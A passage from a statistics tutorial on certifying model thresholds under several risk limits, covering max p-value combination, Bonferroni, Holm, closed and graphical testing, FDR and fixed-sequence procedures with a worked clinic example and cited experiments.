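where 1{ } equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Requiring this to be at most α and multiplying both sides by P( Y = y ) gives

E[ L · 1{Y = y} ] ≤ α · P( Y = y ) = α − α · P( Y ≠ y ).

Moving the last term to the left gives the new form of the limit:

E[ L · 1{Y = y} + α · 1{Y ≠ y} ] ≤ α.

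Every case outside the class now has a loss equal to the limit α, so these cases don't affect whether the average is above or below α. The new loss lies between 0 and 1 if the old one did, and its risk is included in the maximum with the others.

The same algebra works for hospitals, age bands or scanner models, with group membership in place of the label. Groups may overlap, since the maximum rule is valid under any dependence. The clinic must know each calibration patient's group, but the model never uses that information when it runs. Ten hospitals with the same error limit add ten risks, and each test still runs at level δ.

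However, the rewriting can require much more data for rare classes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 calibration patients have the disease and the model misses 10 of them. The error rate in the class is 5%, five points below the 10% limit. The rewritten score is (10 + 0.10 × 800)/1,000 = 9%, only one point below. In general, rewriting multiplies the gap between the error rate and the limit by the class's share of the patients. Under Hoeffding's formula, a class that makes up a fifth of the patients needs five times as much data after rewriting as it would if the clinic tested that class on its own.

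Testing them on their own is also valid, just as it was for the answered cases. The p-values for the same 10 misses differ enormously:

| Test of the 10% limit for diseased patients | p-value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, rewritten loss on all 1,000 | 0.82 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, rewritten loss on all 1,000 | 0.43 |
| Hoeffding, 200 diseased patients only | 0.37 |
| Betting, rewritten loss on all 1,000 | 0.035 |
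| Exact binomial, 200 diseased patients only | 0.008 |

Betting works well on the rewritten loss because the 800 uninformative cases leave the gambler's capital unchanged. Each case multiplies the capital by 1 + ν(α − L), and for a healthy patient L equals α, so the factor is exactly 1. A constant stake of ν = 0.56, which would have to be fixed in advance and happens to suit a class error rate of 5%, turns one unit into about 28. The p-value is the reciprocal, about 0.035. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values throughout, which suit the rewritten loss poorly when a class is rare. A clinic with a binary loss would do better to count errors within the class and use the binomial test.

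If all classes have the same limit, their rewritten risks share the same α and n, and the p-value never falls as the score rises. The class with the largest rewritten score therefore has the largest p-value, and only that p-value needs to be calculated. That class may not have the highest error rate. The clinic's 800 healthy patients had 50 false alarms, an error rate of 6.25%, and their rewritten score is 7%. The diseased class has a lower error rate but a higher rewritten score, 9%, because it has fewer patients.

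Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested a class limit together with an overall limit on BERT, a language model that they sped up by skipping parts of its computation. The task was to decide how two sentences are logically related, with three possible labels. The loss was 1 whenever the full model was right and the faster version wrong. They capped this loss at 15% in the worst class and varied the overall limit from 2.5% to 20%, with δ = 0.10 and 100 random splits of the data. When the overall limit was strict, it determined which settings passed, and the loss in the worst class stayed well below 15%. As the overall limit loosened, the class limit became the one that determined which settings passed. This has to happen by the time the overall limit reaches 15%, because the overall loss is a weighted average of the class losses and can't exceed 15% if every class is within 15%.

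### How much caution the rule wastes

Farzaneh and Simeone note that the largest p-value may be conservative. This happens when a setting is close to several limits at once. Suppose a pair of thresholds barely breaks both of the clinic's original limits. Each exact binomial test at level 0.10 passes the pair with probability just under 10%. If the tests were independent, the pair would pass both about 1% of the time. The clinic's losses are slightly negatively correlated, since no case is both wrong and referred, and this lowers the figure to roughly half a per cent, far below the 10% the clinic was prepared to accept.

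Requiring a setting to pass every test gives extra protection against bad settings, but it also rejects good settings more often. If a setting meets two limits so narrowly that it passes each test with probability 80%, it passes both with probability 64% when the tests are independent. This probability can range from 60% to 80%, depending on how the tests are correlated.

The maximum rule may waste little in practice. In the image-screening experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a large grid of settings, chose one with a search procedure designed for the problem, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The chosen setting broke a limit in 10% of the splits, exactly the δ they had set. A search that pushes the thresholds as far as the tests allow probably tends to end near Berger's worst case, where only one of the two limits is in doubt.

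No valid formula can give a combined p-value below the largest individual one if the formula is monotone, meaning that smaller p-values never weaken the case for certification. To see why, suppose a setting barely breaks limit 1 and meets all the others so easily that their p-values are practically zero. The combined value then depends only on p_1. If p_1 is uniformly distributed, as a p-value with no slack is at the limit, a valid combined value cannot be smaller than p_1. Raising the other p-values cannot lower the combined value, and the same reasoning applies to every limit. Wang and Owen prove a more general theorem, for tests of whether at least r out of m claims hold. Lehmann had already shown in 1952, as Berger explains, that under stronger conditions the rule of using the largest p-value is the most powerful non-randomised test with a monotone rejection region.

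Giving up monotonicity does increase power, in a strange way. Suppose the two scores are independent and normally distributed with known variances. The clinic could certify a setting if both p-values are at most 0.10, or both lie between 0.10 and 0.20, or both between 0.20 and 0.30, and so on up to 0.50. If the setting breaks limit 1, p_1 falls in any one of these bands with probability at most 10%. The chance that it lands in the same band as p_2 is therefore also at most 10%, so the test is valid. It certifies every setting that the maximum rule certifies, as well as some that the maximum rule does not.

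It also certifies a setting with p-values of 0.45 and 0.45 but refuses one with 0.45 and 0.01, which has stronger evidence on one limit and equal evidence on the other, and no clinic could defend that decision. For the setting that passed both tests with probability 64%, the chance of certification rises only to about 65%. Nearly all the improvement comes where certification was already unlikely. Wang and Owen conclude that although such tests always beat the monotone ones in theory, they are usually too unreasonable to use.

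More powerful tests exist for people who know more about their data. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, construct one for normally distributed measurements with known variances and correlations. It has the same false-rejection rate as the standard likelihood ratio test and more power against every alternative. The clinic doesn't know the shape of its losses' distribution or how the losses are correlated, so using this test would mean giving up the distribution-free guarantee. The clinic would gain more from better p-values for the individual limits, such as the exact binomial p-value in place of Hoeffding's.

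## What changes when many settings are tried?

Taking the largest p-value gives each pair of thresholds one combined p-value, so a clinic that tries 30 pairs runs 30 tests. If all 30 pairs barely break a limit and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one pair passes at δ = 0.10 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making one or more false rejections among all the hypotheses tested. For the clinic, a false rejection means certifying a setting that breaks a limit, so

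FWER = P( at least one certified setting breaks a limit ).

The correction for multiple testing needs to account for the K settings, but not for the m limits. A clinic with 30 settings and two limits would halve its cut-off for no benefit if it corrected for all 60 tests, since each setting already has to pass both of its tests.

The University of Chicago lecture notes *Multiple Testing* distinguish strong control, which keeps the FWER below δ whichever hypotheses are true, from weak control, which does so only when all of them are true. Weak control would be useless to the clinic because a procedure could satisfy it by checking whether any of the 30 pairs is good and, if so, certifying all 30.

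### The Learn then Test theorem

Suppose a procedure has strong control of the FWER at level δ, and let Λ̂ be the set of settings it certifies. The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues, written for several limits, is that

P( R_l(λ) ≤ α_l for every limit l and every λ in Λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

To prove this, let B be the set of settings that break at least one limit. The clinic doesn't know B, but B is fixed because the true risks don't depend on the calibration data. By the definition of the FWER, Λ̂ contains a member of B with probability at most δ. Otherwise, every setting in Λ̂ meets all its limits, including the one the clinic picks.

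This argument doesn't depend on how the clinic picks among the certified pairs, so the clinic can use the same 1,000 patients to choose. It can also switch to another certified pair when a doctor goes on leave, because a single δ covers all of the certified pairs together.

Selection bias still affects the score of the chosen pair. If its referral score is 14%, the theorem guarantees only that the true rate is at most 20%. The clinic can choose freely among the candidates, but it can't use the calibration data to decide which candidates to list. If it sees a promising region and adds ten more pairs there, the calibration data has influenced K, and the theorem no longer applies.

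### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's rule certifies a setting if its combined p-value is at most δ/K. If K_0 of the settings are bad, the probability of certifying any of them is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

FWER ≤ K_0 × δ/K ≤ δ.

The δ/K cut-off is safe however the p-values depend on each other. *Multiple Testing* also shows that no single higher cut-off is safe in general. Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces, draw a random number from each piece, and assign the numbers to the settings at random. Each setting's p-value is then uniform between 0 and 1, but only one of them can be below 1/K. With a cut-off of δ/K, two false certifications therefore never occur together, so their probabilities add up to exactly δ, and any higher cut-off would push the total above δ.

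Real settings tend to do the opposite, because neighbouring thresholds pass or fail together. With ten identical bad settings, Bonferroni's rule has an FWER of at most δ/10. The Fashion-MNIST run that Farzaneh and Simeone report setting by setting is close to this case. Its twelve settings form three clusters of four, with calibration errors of about 30%, just over 20% and about 16%. Bonferroni's rule divides δ by twelve, although the search is close to a choice among three settings. The extra strictness didn't matter in that run, because the four best settings had p-values below 10^−12.

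Sture Holm's 1979 procedure improves on Bonferroni's without weakening the guarantee. The clinic sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on up to δ for the last. It stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and certifies the settings with smaller p-values.

To see why this is valid, suppose the procedure first certifies a bad setting at step i. The i − 1 settings before it were all good, so i − 1 is at most K − K_0. The cut-off at step i, δ/(K − i + 1), is therefore at most δ/K_0. A false certification requires at least one of the K_0 bad settings to have a p-value of δ/K_0 or less, which happens with probability at most K_0 × δ/K_0 = δ.

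Suppose the clinic has cut its list to five pairs of thresholds and ranked them from most to least promising before looking at the calibration data. With δ = 0.10, the two procedures give these results.

| Setting | Combined p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Certified by both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_1 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.020 | yes |
| λ_2 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.025 | yes |
| λ_3 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.033 | no |
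| λ_4 | 0.18 | 0.020 | not reached | no |
| λ_5 | 0.06 | 0.020 | not reached | no |

Both procedures certify λ_1 and λ_2. Holm's never certifies fewer settings than Bonferroni's, but if Bonferroni's certifies none, neither does Holm's, because both compare the smallest p-value with δ/K. For a clinic that needs only one working pair, Holm's can therefore only add more pairs to choose from when Bonferroni's has already certified one.

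### The closed testing principle

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976. For every group of settings, the clinic tests the claim that all the settings in the group are bad. It certifies a setting only if it rejects this claim at the full level δ for every group that contains the setting.

The set B of all bad settings is one of these groups, and the claim is true for B. The clinic can certify a member of B only if it rejects this true claim, which happens with probability at most δ. The other tests can only block a certification, just as extra limits do for a single setting.

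Each group can have its own test. With Bonferroni's test, the clinic rejects the claim for a group of s settings if the group's smallest p-value is at most δ/s. This gives exactly Holm's procedure. λ_3 fails because the smallest p-value in the group {λ_3, λ_4, λ_5} is 0.041, which is above 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033.

A less strict test for the groups would certify more settings. Simes's test rejects the claim for a group of s settings if, for some k, the k-th smallest p-value is at most kδ/s. In the group that blocked λ_3, the second smallest p-value is 0.06, which is below 2 × 0.10/3 = 0.067, so the test rejects the claim and the clinic certifies λ_3 as well. But Simes's test is valid only for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. Moving the thresholds apart turns wrong answers into referrals, so the clinic has little basis for assuming that its combined p-values have one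 of those kinds of dependence.

A clinic that knew the joint distribution of its p-values could correct for the correlation directly. *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures* (Bretz, Posch and colleagues, 2011) describes group tests that do this and are more powerful than Bonferroni's. Otherwise, the clinic could estimate the distribution by resampling its patients, but the guarantee would then be only approximate.

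Closed testing also takes a lot of computing if every group of settings is tested, because 30 settings form 2^30 − 1 groups, more than a billion. When each group is tested with a Bonferroni correction, Holm's procedure reaches the same decisions in at most 30 steps.

### Passing the budget along a graph

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures treat all settings alike, but the clinic usually has some idea which ones are promising. Sequential graphical testing uses that knowledge. Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch published the method in 2009 for clinical trials. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* (Robertson, Wason and Bretz, 2020) gives the example of a diabetes trial with two doses of a drug, where the researchers test a secondary outcome only after the drug succeeds on the primary one.

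In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues use, each setting is a node in a graph, and the procedure is as follows.

1. Before calibration, give each setting λ_i an error budget δ_i, with the budgets adding up to δ. Draw arrows between settings and give each arrow from λ_i to λ_j a weight g_ij between 0 and 1. The weights leaving a setting may add up to at most 1.
2. Find any setting whose combined p-value is at most its budget, and certify it. If there is none, stop.
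3. Pass the budget of the certified setting λ_i along its arrows, so that each remaining λ_j gains δ_i × g_ij.
4. Remove λ_i and reconnect the arrows around it. The new weight from λ_k to λ_j is (g_kj + g_ki g_ij)/(1 − g_ki g_ik).
5. Return to step 2.

The numerator in step 4 adds the route through λ_i to the direct route. Some budget would have gone from λ_k to λ_i and straight back, and the denominator shares it among the other arrows.

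In the same five-setting example, suppose each setting starts with a budget of 0.02 and has a single arrow of weight 1 to the next. λ_1 passes because its p-value of 0.003 is below 0.02, and its budget moves to λ_2, which then has 0.04. λ_2 also passes, and its 0.04 moves to λ_3, which then has 0.06 and passes with a p-value of 0.041. λ_4 then has 0.08 but fails because its p-value is 0.18. λ_5 still has only 0.02, which is too little for it to pass, so the procedure stops with three certified settings, one more than Holm's procedure certifies.

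The result doesn't depend on the order of certification. If the clinic starts with λ_2, whose p-value is also below 0.02, the threshold for λ_3 rises to 0.04 and the arrow from λ_1 now leads to λ_3. Certifying λ_1 then raises the threshold for λ_3 to 0.06, as before.

The choice of graph affects which settings are certified. An arrow from λ_3 to λ_5 instead of to λ_4 would have given λ_5 a budget of 0.08, enough to certify it. But the clinic can know this only after seeing the p-values, and a graph drawn then carries no guarantee. Holm's procedure corresponds to a graph with equal budgets and equal arrows between all pairs of settings. When λ_1 passes, a quarter of its 0.02 goes to each of the other four, raising their budgets to 0.025. Putting the whole budget on λ_1 and keeping the chain of arrows gives fixed-sequence testing.

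Graphical testing is valid for much the same reason as Holm's procedure. If every good setting were removed from the graph, only the bad settings in B would remain, each with some budget. These final budgets are fixed and add up to at most δ. In the real procedure, every setting certified before the first false certification is good, and removing good settings can only raise the budgets of the rest. The first bad setting to pass must therefore have a p-value no larger than its final budget. By Bonferroni's argument, the probability that any bad setting has a p-value that small is at most δ.

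### A million pairs of thresholds

Clinical trials typically apply graphs to a handful of hypotheses, such as those for two major and two minor outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried them on about a million hypotheses, using the previous section's image-screening system with two limits.

The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One threshold determined how unusual a picture had to look before the system screened it out, and the other determined how many labels the system listed for the rest. Each threshold had 1,001 values, which makes 1,002,001 pairs. The limits were 5% for screening and 1% for omitted labels, with δ = 0.10. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers used 8,000 pictures for calibration and 2,000 for evaluation.

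Bonferroni's rule would require a p-value of about one in ten million here. The researchers instead used the fact that each risk moves in a known direction as one threshold changes and the other stays fixed. In one graph, they divided the budget equally among the 1,001 values of the screening threshold and placed each share, about 0.0001, at the setting with the longest label lists for that value. When a setting passes, its budget moves towards settings with shorter lists and can also move between neighbouring values of the screening threshold. In another graph, they put the whole budget in one corner of the grid and spread it outwards. This helps if most settings near the corner pass, but early failures can stop the budget from reaching the rest, and other designs had more power in this experiment.

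Graphical testing produced the 10% failure rate mentioned in the previous section. That rate equals δ, so the correction for a million settings left little of the allowed failure probability unused. The calibrated system also screened out more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures, which it was supposed to flag as foreign.

The match with δ is less precise than it looks, because 2,000 pictures are not many for checking a 1% limit. A setting with a true omission rate of 0.8% would show a rate above 1% on roughly 13% of evaluation sets of this size. Some settings that met both limits may therefore have been recorded as failures by chance.

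The raw screening scores all lay between 0.890 and 0.899, so a grid of 1,000 equal steps from 0 to 1 would have had only nine useful values. The researchers rescaled the scores by hand and note that one could use the training data to do this. Using the training data is safer in a real deployment because it keeps the calibration data out of the design of the grid.

### Uniform bounds

Instead of using multiple testing, the clinic can compute an upper bound R⁺(λ) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies above the true risk for all settings at once. It can then use any setting whose bound is at or below the limit α. The bound doesn't depend on α, so the clinic could choose the limit after seeing the results.

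On a finite grid of K settings, Bonferroni's rule already provides such a bound by calculating each setting's upper confidence bound at level δ/K. More elaborate bounds cover a continuous range of thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive one for a system that lists the objects in a photograph. The list for a given photograph changes only when the threshold crosses a label's score. With 4,000 photographs and 80 labels, the thresholds therefore produce at most 320,001 different patterns of losses, and the bound depends on that number.

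In practice the uniform bound was loose. The researchers simulated a risk that falls below the limit only in the middle of the range, with 5,000 examples, 1,000 settings and a limit of 20%. Bonferroni's rule certified settings up to λ = 0.56, and the uniform bound certified none. The gap was much smaller on real photographs when up to half of the listed labels could be false. Both methods gave a median of five labels, and at the 90th percentile the uniform bound gave 12 and Bonferroni's rule 13. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the bound very conservative until n reaches about 100,000. They point out that it must hold even for settings nowhere near the limit, which is more than necessary.

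Uniform bounds are even less attractive when there are several limits. Suppose half of the settings break only the error limit and the other half break only the referral limit. If each risk has its own uniform bound with failure probability δ, a failure of either bound can cause a false certification, so the probability of one can reach 2δ. The clinic would therefore have to divide δ by m, whereas with combined p-values it divides only by K.

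### The false discovery rate

Farzaneh and Simeone suggest that when K is large, a user may tolerate some bad settings as long as they form a small part of the certified set. The false discovery proportion is the share of certified settings that are bad, counted as 0 if the set is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over calibration sets. The proportion is never above 1, and it is above 0 only when at least one bad setting is certified, so the FDR is at most the FWER, as *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) proves in a lemma. Controlling the FDR at level δ is therefore a weaker requirement than controlling the FWER at the same level.

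The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kδ/K, and certifies the k settings with the smallest p-values. In the five-setting example, the fourth smallest p-value, 0.06, is below its threshold of 0.08, so the procedure certifies four settings.

| Procedure | Certified settings | Conditions on dependence | Safe to pick any certified setting? |
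|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3, λ_5 | none | no |
| Bonferroni | λ_1, λ_2 | none | yes |
| Holm | λ_1, λ_2 | none | yes |
| Chain of arrows | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 | none | yes |
| Closed testing with Simes | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 | independence or some positive dependence | yes |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3, λ_5 | independence or some positive dependence | no |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | λ_1, λ_2 | none | no |

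On these numbers, Benjamini–Hochberg certifies the same settings as no correction at all. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid under any dependence, divides δ by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For five settings this sum is 2.28, and the advantage over Holm disappears. (A version for e-values, e-BH, needs neither the extra division nor a condition on dependence.)

The more serious problem arises when the clinic chooses a setting. Suppose it tests 20 pairs of thresholds. Ten meet both limits so easily that their p-values are almost zero, and ten barely break the error limit. If the tests are independent, Benjamini–Hochberg has an FDR of 5%. But the ten good pairs raise the p-value cut-off for the bad ones to at least 11 × 0.10/20 = 0.055, so at least one bad pair is certified about 43% of the time. The bad pairs have their thresholds closest together, so they make too many errors but refer the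 fewest patients. A clinic that picks the certified pair with the fewest referrals would therefore deploy a bad one about 43% of the time, compared with about 5% under Bonferroni's rule.

If the clinic picked a pair from the certified set at random, the probability of picking a bad one would equal the FDR, so the guarantee still holds when the choice does not depend on the data. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves a related result for independent tests, that FDR control also holds for any subset the user selects without regard to the p-values. But by picking at random, the clinic would lose the main benefit of a certified set, which is that it can look for the pair that suits it best.

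FDR control may not hold for a subset of the discoveries. Statisticians have known this since at least 2001, when Finner and Roters described how researchers can "cheat with FDR" by trimming a list of discoveries afterwards. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) explains that discarding true discoveries shrinks the denominator and can raise the false share. Even keeping only the smallest p-values is unsafe if the user decides how many to keep after seeing the data, as *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes. FWER control does extend to every subset. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) discusses this difference for brain images, where researchers want to draw conclusions about one region after testing the whole brain. Deploying one setting trims the list to a single entry, whose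 false share is either 0 or 1.

Farzaneh and Simeone's general algorithm lets the user control either error rate and then use the data in any way to select a setting. Their proof that the selected setting meets its limit covers only the version that controls the FWER.

Newer methods restore some of the freedom. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* both produce a collection of subsets, and the user can choose among them after seeing the data while keeping the FDR below δ. A clinic that deploys one setting still needs FWER control. If every way of choosing a single setting from the collection has to be safe, that includes a rule that picks a bad one whenever there is one. The probability that the collection contains a subset consisting of one bad setting must then be at most δ, which is FWER control.

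FDR control makes more sense for drawing up a shortlist. Robertson and colleagues consider FWER control unnecessarily strict for exploratory analyses that researchers will follow up with a confirmatory test. The clinic could use Benjamini–Hochberg to reduce 1,000 pairs of thresholds to 20 and then test those 20 on a new sample of patients using Holm's procedure. The guarantee would come entirely from the new sample.

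## How does testing in a fixed order work?

Bonferroni's and Holm's cut-offs get stricter as the list of settings grows. With fixed-sequence testing, the clinic can test every setting at the full δ, however long the list, as long as it chooses the order beforehand and stops at the first failure. The steps are:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, put the K settings in order, usually with the most promising first.
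2. Compare the combined p-value of the first setting with δ.
3. If it is at most δ, certify the setting and test the next one, again at level δ.
4. At the first p-value above δ, stop. Certify nothing further, however small the remaining p-values are.

The clinic can then deploy any certified setting, as with the other procedures that control the FWER.

### Why each test can use the full δ

Let λ_b be the earliest setting in the order that breaks a limit. Every setting before λ_b is good, so certifying those is not an error. Because the procedure stops at a failure, it can only certify a bad setting further along if it has already certified λ_b. A false certification of any kind therefore includes a false certification of λ_b, and

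FWER = P( the procedure certifies λ_b ) ≤ P( p_b ≤ δ ) ≤ δ,

where p_b is the combined p-value of λ_b. If every setting is good, the FWER is zero.

The proof doesn't use K, so the level stays the same for any number of settings. The number of limits doesn't matter either, because p_b is the largest of the m p-values. The p-values may depend on each other in any way. The clinic doesn't need to know which setting is λ_b, but λ_b must be the same setting for every calibration sample the clinic might have drawn.

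Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the FWER equals P( p_b ≤ δ ). This is exact if the earlier settings always pass whenever λ_b would, for instance because the p-values never decrease along the order. Otherwise, P( p_b ≤ δ ) is an upper bound, since the procedure sometimes stops before it reaches λ_b. When equality holds and p_b is uniformly distributed, the FWER is exactly δ, the full failure probability the clinic allowed. Under Bonferroni's rule, the FWER is usually far below δ.

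The grid and the p-value determine how close the chance of a false pass comes to δ in a real search. Suppose only the clinic's 10% error limit is in doubt. With 1,000 cases, the exact binomial test passes a setting with up to 87 errors. On a fine grid, λ_b might have a true error rate of 10.1% and would then pass about 8% of the time. On a coarse grid where the error rate jumps from 9% to 11%, λ_b would pass only about 1% of the time. Hoeffding's formula allows at most 66 errors, so even the 10.1% setting would pass in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

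### Two ways to break the proof

Suppose the clinic sorts its settings by their p-values on the calibration data and then tests them in that order. λ_b is then whichever bad setting has the smallest p-value, so P( p_b ≤ δ ) can be far above δ. The procedure certifies every setting with a p-value of at most δ, just as it would with no correction.

Trying a few orders and keeping the best result is a milder version of the same mistake. If both ends of the list contain bad settings, the forward and reverse orders each have their own λ_b. Running both at the full δ = 0.10 can falsely certify a setting up to 19% of the time if the two p-values are independent, and up to 2δ of the time in general. Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman (2020), in *Familywise Error Rate Control by Interactive Unmasking*, note that analysts often try several algorithms or parameters on the same data until the results look satisfying,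 which invalidates the error control.

Duan and colleagues let the data guide the choice by hiding part of each p-value. With their masking parameter at 0.1, for example, an analyst who sees 0.04 cannot tell whether the real p-value is 0.04 or 0.64. The visible part of a uniform p-value is independent of the hidden part, so the analyst can use the visible part to decide which hypotheses to drop. However, their proof requires the p-values of the true null hypotheses to be independent of each other and of the other p-values. The clinic's p-values all come from the same 1,000 patients, so the method's guarantee would not apply to them.

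The proof also fails if the clinic continues testing after a failure. Even if λ_b fails, as it should, each later bad setting the clinic tests has its own chance of δ to pass by luck. If the clinic stops only at the second failure, two bad settings get a chance to pass, and the FWER can again reach 2δ. To continue past r failures, the clinic can test each setting at level δ/(r + 1), because a false certification requires one of the first r + 1 bad settings to pass.

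### The order affects power, not validity

In the five-setting example, the combined p-values are 0.003, 0.012, 0.041, 0.18 and 0.06, and δ is 0.10. In the given order, λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 pass and λ_4 fails, so the procedure stops without testing λ_5, even though its p-value of 0.06 is below δ. In the reverse order, λ_5 passes and λ_4 fails, so the clinic can certify only λ_5.

Both results carry the same guarantee, because the proof works for any order the clinic fixes beforehand, but they differ a lot in usefulness. Since λ_4 is the only setting with a p-value above 0.10, the procedure certifies exactly the settings that come before it. It would certify four settings if λ_4 came last and none if λ_4 came first, which would happen one time in five if the clinic picked the order at random.

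The procedure can stop early even when every setting on a long list is good. If each of ten good settings passes with probability 95% and the tests are independent, the procedure gets through all ten only about 60% of the time. In practice, the settings share calibration data and tend to pass or fail together, which makes an early stop less likely.

In some problems, the settings can be ordered so that fixed-sequence testing certifies the same ones as testing each at δ with no correction, but with a valid guarantee. For example, if the clinic only had to limit referrals, it could start with the thresholds together, where the model refers nobody, and move them gradually apart. Referrals never fall along this path, so the p-value never falls either.

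With two opposed limits, the combined p-value is high at both ends of this natural order and low somewhere in the middle, if it is low anywhere. A single sequence that starts at either end will therefore almost always stop at the first test.

### Several starting points

The multi-start version of Angelopoulos and colleagues deals with this problem by starting the sequence at several places. The clinic chooses J starting points in advance. From each one, it moves along the order and certifies settings until a p-value exceeds δ/J. It skips any starting point it has already certified. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a coarse, evenly spaced set of about 20 starting points, and recommend this version when neighbouring p-values are highly correlated but the location of the minimum is unclear.

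The proof applies the same argument to each starting point. A false certification can happen only if the earliest bad setting at or after some starting point has a p-value of at most δ/J. Each such setting has at most a δ/J chance of this, and there are at most J of them, so the chance of any false certification is at most δ. If several starting points fall in the same run of good settings, they share an earliest bad setting, and the true FWER is lower than δ.

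Using several starting points makes the test stricter, but less so than correcting for every setting. With 1,000 patients, a 10% error limit and the exact binomial test, a setting can pass with up to 87 errors in a single sequence, up to 75 in a sequence with 20 starting points, and up to about 65 under Bonferroni's rule over 1,000 settings.

### The fallback procedure and its origin in clinical trials

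Peter Bauer described fixed-sequence testing in a 1991 article on clinical trials, where researchers often want to test several effects of one drug. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) covers the method for outcomes that researchers can rank by clinical relevance or likelihood of success. Researchers must choose the method before they see the results.

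Some trial hypotheses have a natural order. Researchers may test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one and then whether it is better, without adjusting for multiple tests if this is the only outcome. The FDA warns that if the drug passes the "not much worse" test, researchers can't then test both its superiority and its effect on a second outcome at the full 5%, because either test could produce a false positive. They have to run the two tests in a fixed order or split the 5% between them.

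In a trial, a single failure on an early outcome ends the sequence and rules out claiming success on a later one, however strong the evidence. Wiens (2003) proposed a compromise, the fixed sequence Bonferroni procedure, which Wiens and Dmitrienko (2005) developed as the fallback procedure. It assigns each hypothesis its own share of δ in advance. If a hypothesis passes, its whole budget is added to the next one's share. If it fails, its budget is lost, but testing continues with the next hypothesis's own share.

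The chain of arrows in the previous section's graphical example is a fallback procedure with equal shares of 0.02. The table compares it with the other two methods, in both orders. The multi-start version begins at the first and third places in the order and tests at 0.05.

| Procedure | Certified, order λ_1 to λ_5 | Certified, order λ_5 to λ_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 | λ_5 |
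| Two starting points | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 | λ_3, λ_2, λ_1 |
| Fallback, equal shares | λ_1, λ_2, λ_3 | λ_2, λ_1 |

In the reverse order, λ_5, λ_4 and λ_3 fail under the fallback procedure because each has a budget of only 0.02. λ_2 then passes with its own 0.02, which raises the budget for λ_1 to 0.04. λ_1 also passes, so the clinic still gets two settings.

Dividing the budget unequally can protect a particular setting. Giving 0.04 to λ_1 and 0.06 to λ_5 would certify λ_1, λ_2 and λ_5 in the original order, but not λ_3, whose p-value of 0.041 is just above the 0.04 passed down to it. No division of the budget could certify both λ_3 and λ_5 in this order, because λ_4 fails and so cannot pass λ_3's share on to λ_5, and the two together require 0.101, more than the total budget of 0.1.

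Fallback also suits a grid with two parameters, which has no obvious order. In the image-screening experiment of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the graph with equally divided budgets was a fallback procedure. They also designed a two-stage sequence for the same grid. The first stage uses δ/2 to find a screening threshold that meets the first limit. The second stage keeps that threshold fixed and tests values of the other threshold in sequence until a pair of thresholds no longer meets both limits.

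### Simulated losses and labelled photographs

Angelopoulos and colleagues included fixed-sequence testing in the previous section's simulation, which had 5,000 examples, 1,000 settings and a V-shaped risk. They made the losses of neighbouring settings strongly correlated and judged each method by the largest λ it certified.

With a limit of 20%, fixed-sequence testing and Bonferroni's rule both reached λ = 0.56 to two decimal places, although Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed-sequence testing as less conservative. Taking the largest λ with a score below the limit gave 0.73, but with no guarantee.

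The result was slightly better on the real photographs from the previous section, which came from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The risk was the average share of false labels in the list of objects. A high threshold gives short, mostly correct lists, so it is natural to test from high thresholds to low ones. A lower threshold can also add correct labels, so the risk doesn't rise at every step, but fixed-sequence testing doesn't require it to.

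Angelopoulos and colleagues used 100 random splits, each with 1,000 photographs for evaluation. Up to half of the labels were allowed to be false, and within that limit a longer list is better. Fixed-sequence testing gave a median of six labels, compared with five for the other two methods. At the 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles it gave 9, 13 and 21 labels, the same as Bonferroni's rule. It gave longer lists again only at the 99.9th percentile, with 26 labels against 24. The multi-start version gave 25 there and otherwise matched the single sequence.

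These gains are smaller than the "large power improvements" that Angelopoulos and colleagues report across their experiments. The sample sizes probably explain much of this. With 5,000 examples and a 20% limit, moving the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.0001 lowers the highest passing score by only about 1.2 percentage points. The difference would be much larger for a clinic with 200 patients. With a 10% error limit and the exact binomial test, a single sequence allows 14 errors, while Bonferroni's rule over 1,000 settings allows five.

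### Selecting low-risk cancer patients

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) shows both the benefit of a fixed order and the drawback of stopping early. The study aimed to select lung cancer patients who were unlikely to have an adverse event within a few months. A survival model predicts each patient's chance of staying event-free, and the setting λ is the lowest predicted chance that qualifies a patient for selection. The requirement is that at most 10% of the selected patients have an event within the chosen period, with δ = 0.10.

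They compared three ways of choosing λ from 200 candidates:

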